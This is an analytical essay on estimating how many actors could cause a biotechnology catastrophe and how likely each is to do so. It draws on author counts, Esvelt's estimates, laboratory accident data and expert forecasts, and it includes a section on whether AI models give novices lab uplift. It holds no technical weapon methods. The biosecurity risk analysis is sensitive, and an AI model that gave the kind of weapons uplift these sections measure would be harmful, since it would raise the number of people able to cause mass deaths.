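Under Sotos's "full stack" rule, an actor counts only if it has, or can acquire, the means to obtain and deliver the weapon. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, he puts E for nuclear weapons at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though weapon designs are comparatively well known. Other governments have nuclear weapons, but he does not treat their arsenals as able to end civilization. If the event were the death of 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, several more leaders would probably count.

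E rises only when somebody gains the power to trigger the event independently, even though thousands of people build, guard and operate each arsenal. With two actors, each can have a yearly chance of causing the event of at most 0.00035, or about one in 2,900, if the LD50 is to be at least 1,000 years. With 10,000 actors, the limit for each is about one in 14 million.

The words "can acquire" set no time limit. A company might buy missing equipment in a month, while a student might need ten years to learn a missing skill. Because P is a chance per year, it makes sense to count the actors who could complete every stage within a year.

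### Authors in PubMed

No list of names exists for biotechnology, so Sotos used scientific authorship as a proxy. In August 2017, he searched PubMed for papers from 2008 to 2015 under "genetic techniques", one of about 27,000 standard terms in the database's index. The search returned 594,458 publications. Removing letters, comments, news items and interviews left 585,004, which listed 1,555,661 different author names. About 179,765 of those names appeared on five or more papers.

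Sotos assumed that a civilization-ending technology would one day come from a genetic technique nobody had yet described, and that people who publish on genetic techniques could then use it. The count of 180,000 is therefore a pool of people who could act after such a discovery. He thought the number of people actually engineering organisms was "far smaller", and he used an E of 10,000, about one-eighteenth of the pool, when he calculated an LD01 of 10 years. In his 2021 paper, he used all 180,000 as E. At a P of one in 10 million, that change alone cuts the LD01 from 10 years to less than seven months.

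Sotos calls 179,765 a maximum because some authors publish under more than one name. Name variants inflate the list of 1.5 million, but they can also shrink the shorter list of prolific authors. A scientist with eight papers, four as "J. Smith" and four as "John Smith", would be missing from the shorter list. Shared names also cause errors, since five people who each wrote one paper under the same name would be counted as one prolific author.

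Including people without the relevant skills probably inflates the count much more. An author list does not distinguish the person who did the laboratory work from the statistician who analysed the results or the professor who obtained the grant. A specialist who tests patients for inherited diseases may publish under the same heading without having engineered an organism. A publication record is also no evidence that its author has the materials, the equipment or any means of delivery, so the proxy covers only some of the conditions in Sotos's rule.

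The search also misses anyone who trained after 2015 and people who don't publish. Technicians often do skilled work without becoming authors, companies keep much of their research private, and a secret state programme would be unlikely to publish its results.

Teams can raise or lower the count. Three specialists who each lack a necessary skill add nothing to E individually, but together they may count as one actor. If every attempt required ten people from the list, 180,000 people could form at most 18,000 separate teams at any one time, and almost none of those teams would ever form.

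Medical work could add many people besides researchers to the count. Sotos imagines a future in which hospitals routinely engineer genetic treatments for individual patients. If the world had as many hospitals per person as the European Union, it would have about 200,000, with perhaps a million people doing this work. Keeping the LD01 at 10 years would then require a P below one in a billion, which Sotos thinks might be impossible "given human nature".

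### Billionaires

In the 2021 paper, Sotos also considers the objection that knowledge is not enough, because an actor would need money to hire scientists and buy equipment. Sotos therefore counted the people and families rich enough to pay. There were 2,755 with at least $1 billion, 228 with at least $10 billion and two dozen with at least $50 billion. For comparison, the budget of the US National Institutes of Health in 2020 was $42 billion.

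None of these people needs to be a scientist. The PubMed count depends on the assumption that anyone with the knowledge can get the money, and the wealth count on the assumption that anyone rich enough can hire people who have the knowledge. Either assumption could be wrong. Sotos also does not know the price, and his support for the $1 billion figure is the opinion of one molecular geneticist he knew in 2014. He leaves out governments and companies, many of which could spend that much.

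### Esvelt's 30,000

In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could assemble a virus by following the most straightforward published instructions. He started with the roughly 2,500 doctorates in virology that American universities had awarded over the previous 20 years. He added at least three times as many scientists from other fields who also work with viruses, bringing the total to 10,000, then tripled this because the United States trains about a third of such scientists worldwide.

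This is a better proxy than authorship because it starts from people trained in roughly the relevant work, but it is still rough. Some of those graduates no longer do laboratory work, and the multiplier for other fields is Esvelt's own judgement. He also states the figure with varying confidence, giving "more than 1,000" in his summary, "perhaps 30,000" in the main text, and "at least 30,000" in an interview, Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*.

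A count of doctorates may also go out of date quickly. Esvelt estimates that other laboratories typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance after one year, undergraduates after five, and high-school students after 12 or 13.

Under the full-capability rule, though, his account implies that E for this threat was close to zero in November 2022. He wrote that no public information then allowed anyone to start a new pandemic reliably, however many people had the skill. If somebody published the missing knowledge, E would jump to thousands almost at once, which a steady growth rate describes badly. Suppose that E would jump to 30,000, P is one in 10 million, and the chance of publication is 5% each year. The LD01 is then 3.4 years from the day of publication, but about 13 years from today, because publication may be years away.

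In addition, Esvelt's 30,000 is a count of people who could start a pandemic, which is a smaller event than the end of technical civilization. COVID-19, for example, spread worldwide without ending civilization. Anyone who applies his figure to Sotos's event therefore needs a smaller E or a lower q, the probability that an attempt succeeds.

### What a written protocol leaves out

Many specialists on weapons programmes think such headcounts are far too high. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that the people who make them confuse access to instructions with the ability to carry them out. The instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people cannot fully put into words.

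Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until some of its designers came to work with them. Even then, adapting the process to the site took three more years, for a total of five.

Some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not be aware of it. Some exists only in a team and tends to disappear when the members separate, and some lies in how an organization arranges its work. Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that no single person can possess all of it, and that every stage from selecting an agent to dissemination requires different skills. If she is right, E should be the number of functioning organizations, not graduates, and 30,000 trained people might amount to very few actors.

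Esvelt disagrees. He says that scientists increasingly write step-by-step protocols to remove the need for tacit knowledge, and he takes the rapid spread of techniques to less skilled users as a sign that this has broadly worked. The Soviet comparison is also limited, because Stepnogorsk was trying to manufacture a weapon on an industrial scale. Sotos argues that something that spreads by itself would reduce the problem of delivery but not remove it.

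*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) describes the awkward position this creates for synthetic biologists, whose stated aim is to make biology easier to engineer. E grows if the field achieves that aim, but stays small if tacit knowledge still matters, because outsiders then gain little.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, reaches a very small E with a different argument. He argues that testing how a new agent behaves outside the laboratory is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it, and that neither better biotechnology nor AI makes it much easier. In his view, only an actor with large resources and a deliberate intention to do harm could manage it, so the many people with few resources do not add to E. The argument is theoretical and is made without data. It conflicts with Esvelt's fear that well-meaning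 researchers could do the hardest part and publish it for others to use.

### Few strong actors or many weak ones

The disagreement is partly about how many difficult steps an attempt involves. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but powerful actors are rare.

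The fewer steps an attack requires, the more weak actors matter. Suppose a strong actor has a 95% chance of success at each step and a weak actor has 50%. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about 60% of the time and the weak one about 0.1%, so one strong actor poses about as much risk as 600 weak ones. Over three steps, the chances are 86% and 12.5%, and one strong actor poses only about as much risk as seven weak ones. In the full model in *Who Should We Fear More*, the most likely perpetrator is also a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly become more likely than powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

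E can therefore include people who might not be capable, each weighted by their chance of completing every stage. A thousand people who each have a 1% chance can count as ten actors. These chances must exclude any failure already included in q, or it would be counted twice.

### Whether AI adds actors

An AI system might itself become an actor, or it might help people who could not otherwise cause the event. Sotos thought the second possibility more important. In his example of 3,000 molecular biologists, adding one machine with the same P as each biologist would shorten the LD50 of 231 years by only 28 days. A machine with a 5% chance per year of causing the event would be equivalent to 50,000 more biologists, but he expected less capable software to give that many people the ability to cause it sooner.

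*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus.

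The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

This result does not show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without it), and more of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both no benefit and a more than twofold one.

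These results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, which fits Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices cannot recognize bad advice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a skill the researchers had expected to depend heavily on mentorship.

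Completing the core tasks did not make anybody an actor in Sotos's sense. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to join the tasks into one process. Multiplying the number of undergraduates in the world by 6.6% would therefore not give the number of actors. Multiplying E by 1.4 is not safe either, because if the same gain applied independently at each of ten steps, overall success would rise almost 29-fold. The estimated gain for the three core tasks together was only 1.3, which gives no sign of such compounding, but the trial was too small to rule out much.

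AI developers have since released more capable models, and their own judgements are less reassuring. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, treated the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with novel ones. Anthropic called its conclusion about novel weapons a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability.

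According to the outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already assumed by September that several of its models could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy known weapons. It was now assessing whether a model could replace expert researchers or speed them up. The reviewers wanted more tests with human participants and independent assessments.

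These judgements suggest that E is higher than it would be without AI, but they are not enough to calculate how much higher. "Significantly help" could mean saving a capable team a few months, which adds nobody to E, or supplying the one skill that a rich group lacked, which adds an actor. E also depends on who has access to which version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, with extra biological safeguards on the version for general use. Somebody who can use only the general version should not be counted as if they had the other.

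### From a headcount to a range

No single figure deserves to go into the formula alone, but the stages of the full-capability rule provide a way to build a range.

1. Choose the event and a period, such as a year, and list every stage that an actor would have to complete in that time.
2. Start with the number of people who can complete one stage, preferably the scarcest one with usable data.
3. For each remaining stage, estimate a low and a high share of the people still in the count who could complete it too. These shares are not independent, because trained people are likelier than others to have a laboratory.
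4. Where the work needs a team, divide by the size of the team. Add states, companies and other organizations separately.
5. Calculate the LD01 at both ends. If nobody can yet complete some stage, E is zero for now, and the range shows how far it could jump.

An example count can start with Esvelt's 30,000 people and leave out organizations. In the low case, one in ten has unsupervised access to the equipment and materials, one in ten of those could complete the remaining stages, and the work takes a team of three. That gives 300 people, or 100 actors. In the high case, half have access, half of those could complete the remaining stages, and each can work alone, which gives 7,500 actors. These shares are invented, as they usually are at this step, because nobody has measured them.

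The table sets this range among the other counts, with P held at one in 10 million so that only E changes.

| Who counts | E | LD01 |
|---|---|---|
| People and families with at least $50 billion | 24 | 4,200 years |
| Worked example, low case | 100 | 1,000 years |
| People and families with at least $10 billion | 228 | 440 years |
| Esvelt's lower figure | 1,000 | 100 years |
| People and families with at least $1 billion | 2,755 | 36 years |
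| Worked example, high case | 7,500 | 13 years |
| Sotos's figure after a few innovations | 10,000 | 10 years |
| Esvelt's main estimate | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| Authors of five or more papers | 180,000 | 7 months |
| Hospital staff in Sotos's future scenario | 1,000,000 | 5 weeks |

The range can include AI's effect as another multiplier. Multiplying the high case by 2.62, the top of Hong and colleagues' interval, cuts its LD01 from 13 years to about 5. This applies a result for novices to people with doctorates, so it tests only how sensitive the LD01 is to the multiplier.

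A range this wide can still settle a question if all of it falls on one side of the relevant threshold. At the same P, an LD01 of at least 20 years requires no more than about 5,000 actors. Every wealth count in the table is below that limit, as is Esvelt's lower figure, but his main estimate and the PubMed count are above it. The worked example runs from 100 to 7,500 actors, so it does not settle whether the LD01 is at least 20 years, but it shows where better evidence would help. If a quarter of trained people had unsupervised access to equipment and materials, instead of half, the high case would fall to 3,750 actors and its LD01 would rise to 27 years. A survey of laboratories could check that share far more easily than the actors could be counted.

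## Estimating the yearly chance that an actor causes it

P is the chance that an actor causes the lethal event in a given year, for any reason. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos lists greed, hate, folly, gullibility, lust for power, mental illness, ineptitude and designs that do not fail safely. P therefore applies to a careful scientist who might one day make a mistake as well as to a fanatic planning an attack. The scientist's P may be higher if they handle dangerous material every day.

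Sotos assumed his values of P. His LD01 of 10 years uses one in 10 million a year, the same figure as in Cooper's hypothetical example. Elsewhere he tried one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion, the last of which he called optimistic. With 10,000 actors, these values give an LD01 of between about nine hours and 1,000 years. He compared P to the "doomsday clock", which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also sets by judgement, to show how close it thinks humanity is to disaster.

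Four kinds of evidence could replace the assumption: past plots, laboratory accidents, the years that have passed without a catastrophe, and forecasts.

### People who would want to

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". He argues that this group almost certainly exists, because the population is large and any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting mass destruction. The motive could be ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen.

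Bostrom's argument is convincing for 8 billion people, but a lethal duration depends on how many members of the residual are also among the E actors. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, it has 8,000 members worldwide. A group of 10,000 actors has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 180,000 has about a 16% chance. The argument includes no estimate of the residual's share of the population, so it supports a P above zero but no particular value.

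Averages are also a poor guide to the total risk, because one actor with a high P can add more risk than all the others combined. A survey of thousands of biologists could easily miss that person.

The usual example of such an actor is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bostrom notes that Aum and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. However, Aum's attempts at biological attacks failed, so it never had the full capability needed to count as an actor in Sotos's sense. Aum is good evidence that a rich, organized group can have the motive, but much weaker evidence about P, which applies only to those who also have the means.

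Wanting to kill many people is also different from wanting to end civilization. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written about "omnicidal" agents, meaning those who would kill everyone if they could, distinguishes them from the much larger number of terrorists with political aims. A terrorist who wants territory or recognition needs society to survive. Torres's examples of omnicidal agents include some apocalyptic believers, some radical environmentalists and some mass shooters who wrote that they wished everybody dead. These examples show that the motive exists, but we can't calculate how common it is from them without knowing the size of the population they came from.

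Datasets of past plots give some evidence of how often actors succeed. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, draws on a database of 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Of the 130 attempts that involved biological agents, 26 succeeded. Righetti also cites an older count of 14 cases in the 20th century in which terrorists took an interest in biological weapons. In eight of those cases, they acquired them. Both sources probably miss failures, because a plot that came to nothing is harder to discover.

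Converting such a count into P requires dividing it by the number of people who might have tried, and the result can depend heavily on that number. Suppose each of the 14 cases was an attempt. The world's population averaged roughly 3 billion over the century, so the yearly chance of an attempt was about one in 20 billion per person. At that rate, 10,000 actors would have an LD01 of more than 20,000 years. But hardly any of those 3 billion people had the training to consider such an attempt. If only a million did in an average year, the rate would be one in 7 million and the LD01 would be about seven years.

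Righetti deals with this by using different rates for people with different training. He studied individuals and very small groups who might deliberately cause an epidemic, and estimated that, among those able to do it, about 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million science graduates and 0.01 per million other people. Would-be killers are presumably more likely to choose a method they already understand.

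Righetti put the number of capable people at about 89,000, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic at about 20%, and the yearly probability of such an epidemic at 0.15%. These figures imply about one attempt every 130 years, and a yearly chance of about one in 12 million that the average capable person makes one. This is close to the one in 10 million that Sotos assumed, although Righetti's estimate is for an epidemic that would kill perhaps 2.5 million people.

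The agreement offers limited reassurance because Righetti's 90% range for the yearly probability is wide. It runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, which puts the LD01 anywhere between 50 years and less than nine months. Observing attempts over time could hardly narrow the range, because if the true rate were one attempt every 130 years, a century would have nearly an even chance of passing without any.

Righetti also thought that P could rise along with E. In a scenario where AI systems help people with laboratory work and planning, he increased the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000 and doubled the rate of attempts among those without doctorates in biology. Some people who would never start a hopeless project might start one that looked feasible. Multiplying the larger E by the old P would therefore understate the hazard.

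### Accidents in laboratories

Accidents are easier to count than intentions, because laboratories record infections among their staff. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used such records to argue against experiments that deliberately create pathogens able to start a pandemic. They supported most other research on dangerous organisms and said that laboratories could do almost all of it with little or no risk of a global outbreak.

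Lipsitch and Inglesby multiply the chance that an accident infects somebody by the chance that the infection spreads widely. Their corrected figures, published in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015), put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one high-security laboratory spends on such work with influenza. The pandemic would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory per year.

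A second set of records gives a yearly rate of 0.05% to 0.6% for each full-time worker. A laboratory with ten such workers would then have a yearly risk of roughly 0.5% to 6%, at least 50 times as high as the first method gives. The estimate of P therefore depends heavily on which records an analyst uses. The laboratories behind the two sets may have differed in what they handled or in how thoroughly they reported infections.

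When Lipsitch presented the calculations at a meeting in December 2014, Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had led one of the disputed experiments, replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Righetti cites Fouchier and another scientist, Lynn Klotz, as an example of experts who reached vastly different conclusions using similar models of laboratory accidents.

Fouchier's complaint has some merit. Infection rates from ordinary high-security laboratories may not apply to one that takes extra precautions, and few accidents of the relevant kind have ever happened. But calculating a lethal duration requires a number, and it is more honest to use a wide range than to leave accidents out, which has the same effect as setting their probability to zero.

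The rate also has to be multiplied by the right E, which here is the number of laboratories doing this particular work. Klotz (2019) counted at least fourteen organizations worldwide that had created potential pandemic strains of influenza. If all fourteen worked on them throughout the year, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate per laboratory would give a hazard rate of 0.14% to 1.4% a year. The LD01 for a pandemic with at least 20 million deaths would then be about seven years at the lower hazard rate and about nine months at the higher one.

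Fourteen organizations would then add about as much to the hazard rate as Righetti's 89,000 people, or several times more, because the chance per laboratory is much higher than the chance per person. It makes sense to calculate accidents and attacks separately and then add their hazard rates, because the laboratory rate doesn't apply to everybody who has published on genetics. Most of them never handle anything that could start a pandemic.

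At least one accident of roughly this kind has probably happened. Sotos cites evidence that an organism preserved in a laboratory caused a worldwide pandemic in the late 1970s. One event in about 80 years gives a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 7% for the yearly rate. Because the pandemic came nowhere near ending civilization, it is evidence about how often pathogens escape, not about how often an escape is lethal in Sotos's sense.

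### What a clean record allows

The record contains no case of civilization ending, but this still sets an upper limit on the hazard rate. If the yearly chance of the event is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Civilization has survived about 80 years with nuclear weapons, so the upper limit on the yearly chance that they destroy it is about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, the chance of surviving those 80 years would have been less than 5%. This does not mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3.7%, because that chance also depends on what one believed before looking at the record.

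The limit is very loose. At 3.7% a year, the LD50 would be about 18 years and the LD01 just over three months. A clean record of n years establishes only that the LD01 is at least about n/300 years, so it would take about 6,000 years without a catastrophe to establish an LD01 of at least 20 years. The record sets no lower limit on the yearly chance, since we would also expect a clean record if the event were impossible.

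Eighty years overstates the relevant experience with biotechnology, because few people could engineer organisms for most of that time. Using twenty years instead would raise the limit to 14% a year. The rule also assumes a constant hazard, but the worry about biotechnology is that the hazard is growing.

The economist Robin Hanson, responding to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted the common claim that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. This is a fair challenge to anyone who extrapolates a steady rise. It is less effective against a forecast of sudden change, such as the publication of the missing knowledge that Esvelt feared, because the data would look flat until the change happened.

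More years of data would also not remove a bias in the historical record: people can never observe humanity's extinction in their own past, because nobody would be left to look. Imagine 1,000 worlds, half with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% and half with a risk of 3.7%. After 80 years, about 462 of the safer worlds and 25 of the more dangerous ones would still have people in them, and historians in all of these worlds would find no record of human extinction.

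One can argue that survival is still good evidence of safety, because 95% of the surviving worlds are of the safer kind. The opposing argument is that any historians alive in a dangerous world would also find a clean record, so they cannot use it to work out which kind of world they live in. Philosophers have not settled whether our own existence counts as evidence. The question matters most when the lethal event is extinction, because people who survived a collapse of technical civilization would know it had happened.

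Some people try to extend the clean record from decades to billions of years by arguing that there cannot be an easy way to destroy the world, because it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen (2023) considers this argument in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. People have used it against "ice-nine", the fictional form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. They say that if ice-nine could form easily, it would have done so by now and we would not be here.

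Nielsen replies that molecules can be arranged in so many ways that even billions of years of random events would produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, whereas somebody who understands the chemistry can search directly for a dangerous one. The long natural record is therefore reassuring about accidents of nature but is weak evidence about the risk from deliberate design.

### Forecasts of the hazard rate

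Forecasters can estimate EP directly, without counting the actors or judging their motives. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

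In a separate scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to produce an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The table converts these and other forecasts into LD01s, assuming the yearly chance stays constant. The tournament's questions covered longer periods, so its yearly rates come from the growth in the median forecast between 2030 and 2050.

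| Forecast | Event | Chance per year | LD01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts, baseline | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 3.3 years |
| Institute's experts, if AI matches top virologists | Same | 1.5% | 8 months |
| Institute's experts, if AI enables half of non-experts | Same | 1.25% | 10 months |
| Institute's experts, same scenario with safeguards | Same | 0.4% | 2.5 years |
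| Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 0.06% | 16 years |
| Persuasion Tournament, experts | Same | 0.36% | 2.8 years |

None of these is an LD01 for the end of civilization. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about one person in 80,000.

The 1.5% forecast was conditional on AI matching the virologists, and that condition was met almost at once. Most of the experts had expected this only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. A later survey gives little support for treating 1.5% as the experts' actual forecast from then on.

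In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts after August 2025, when models had already passed the virology test. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks with at least $1 trillion in damage. The groups were made up of different people, so the results don't show that anyone changed their mind. Still, forecasts may overstate how worried people will be after a future event.

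Participants' estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of them gave a chance of 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more. Those chances correspond to LD01s of about 200 years and one year. Parry and colleagues counted both accidents and deliberate releases as "human-caused", which matches Sotos's definition of P, so differing definitions do not explain the gap between the two approaches.

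The same participants had predicted the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks. When 65 of them answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which lengthens the LD01 from 3.3 to 5 years. Such forecasts should respond to evidence in this way, although the trial tested only one of the steps a novice would have to complete to cause an epidemic.

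The trial was also a rare chance to compare the accuracy of superforecasters and virologists. The median superforecaster expected 8% of novices to succeed with the internet alone and 16% with AI as well. The median virologist expected 30% and 40%. In both groups, fewer than 7% of novices succeeded, so the superforecasters were much closer. However, the samples were small, and forecasters who are accurate about a trial may be less accurate about a catastrophe.

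The choice between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts matters because the two groups often disagree. The economist Matt Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the Persuasion Tournament to study whether faster science would still be worthwhile if it brought forward a possible "time of perils", a period that begins when advances in biology suddenly raise the yearly risk from engineered pathogens. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters' and 140 times the yearly risk of extinction. An LD01 for extinction would therefore be about 140 times longer with the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters but called the tournament's forecasts the best available from either group.

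The tournament's medians also give reason to doubt that the hazard is constant. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the experts gave cumulative chances of 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. These imply about 0.15% a year before 2030, 0.36% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% a year afterwards. If the experts meant this pattern, they expected the danger to rise and then fall, perhaps because defences would catch up. But they may have been reluctant to give a much higher number for a later date.

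Forecasts from different panels are also hard to reconcile. The tournament's experts gave 0.15% a year before 2030, half the 0.3% that the institute's experts gave for 2028, but the tournament's event would kill about 80 million people, 800 times the institute's threshold of 100,000. Either the experts think that an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would often go on to kill tens of millions, or the two panels had very different views of the risk.

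Forecasts are least reliable for the largest events. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the tournament's organizers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main debate, because detailed arguments might have given dangerous ideas to others. That was a sensible precaution, but participants answered those questions in surveys without giving reasons, so nobody can check the reasoning behind their forecasts. Only seven specialists in biological risk completed the final survey.

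Defining the event more broadly can produce much higher estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continued. A 10% chance over five years gives an LD01 of less than six months. However, catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A large cyberattack or a market crash could qualify without killing anyone, so these figures are not comparable with the forecasts of epidemics.

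A forecast of EP can be used to confirm a value of P only if E is known, because P is the forecast divided by E. If 30,000 people could start a pandemic, as Esvelt estimated, a yearly chance of 0.3% implies a P of one in 10 million, the figure that Sotos assumed. The same yearly chance implies a P of one in 60 million if E is the 180,000 authors in PubMed, and one in 33,000 if E is 100 capable teams. Calculating a lethal duration does not require this division.

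### From an epidemic to the end of civilization

To apply any of these epidemic forecasts to Sotos's event, one has to multiply the forecast by q, here the probability that such an epidemic ends civilization. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie faced a similar problem when they estimated the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from biology in a 2017 article on the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity. They made three estimates, starting from a survey of researchers, laboratory accidents, and the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

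For the estimate from accidents, they assumed that one in 10,000 resulting pandemics would be an existential catastrophe. They called this figure somewhat arbitrary and meant it to be cautiously low, to test whether biosecurity was worth paying for even if the risk was tiny. Applying it to the institute's 0.3% a year lengthens the LD01 from 3.3 years to more than 30,000. If one epidemic in 100 ended civilization, the LD01 would be about 330 years.

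The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written a series of essays on exaggerated existential risks, objects to such figures. He argues that people who publish high estimates have offered little evidence that a biological attack or accident could destroy humanity or its prospects. Surveys mostly collect the opinions of people who already take the danger seriously, and a model adds little if its most important input is a guess. On this view, a probability such as one in 10,000 is an assumption that can be mistaken for a finding.

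Thorstad's criticism is strongest for q. Records of infections and plots give some evidence of how often an epidemic might start, but no recorded epidemic has ended a modern technical civilization. The criticism is a weaker reason for setting q to zero, because nobody designed past epidemics to kill as many people as possible. His argument leaves the true figure unknown, so it counts against confident claims that LD01 is long as well as confident claims that it is short.

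It is therefore safer to ask how large q would have to be to change a decision. At the median forecast of 0.3% a year, the LD01 for the end of civilization is at least 20 years if no more than one in six such epidemics would end it. At 1.5% a year, the limit is about one in 30. Someone unsure whether q is one in 100 or one in 10,000 can still be fairly sure that it is below both limits. Someone who fears that q might be as high as one in 10 would accept that the LD01 is at least 20 years at 0.3% a year, but not at 1.5%.

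## Choosing between LD50, LD05 and LD01

At a constant hazard rate, LD50, LD05 and LD01 stand in fixed ratios, so any one of them can be used to calculate the other two. The choice still matters because the estimates of E and P may be wrong or go out of date. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos suggested planning with LD05 or LD01 to allow for sudden, unexpected rises in E or P.

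For his 10,000 actors, each with a P of one in 10 million, the LD50 is 693 years, the LD05 51 years and the LD01 10 years. If a discovery after 20 years gave all 180,000 authors in his PubMed count the means to end civilization, the LD50 would drop to 57 years and the LD05 to 22, but the LD01 would still be 10 years, because the cumulative probability reaches 1% before the discovery. An LD50 of 693 years is correct only if E and P stay the same for seven centuries, while the LD01 requires this for only one decade.

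The LD01 has no such protection against an early rise. If the discovery comes after five years instead of 20, the LD01 is 5.3 years. But a government aiming for a defence within ten years would be halfway through the work, while one that had planned around the LD50 might not have started. Sotos's suggestion is probably best understood this way. People who plan with a low percentile are less likely to be unprepared for a sudden rise, even though the percentile does not predict it.

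### The one percent doctrine

Sotos takes this idea from a 2006 book on American counter-terrorism by the journalist Ron Suskind, who read its central passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, the CIA briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists, held a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". In Suskind's view, this separated analysis from action, which American foreign policy had mostly kept together.

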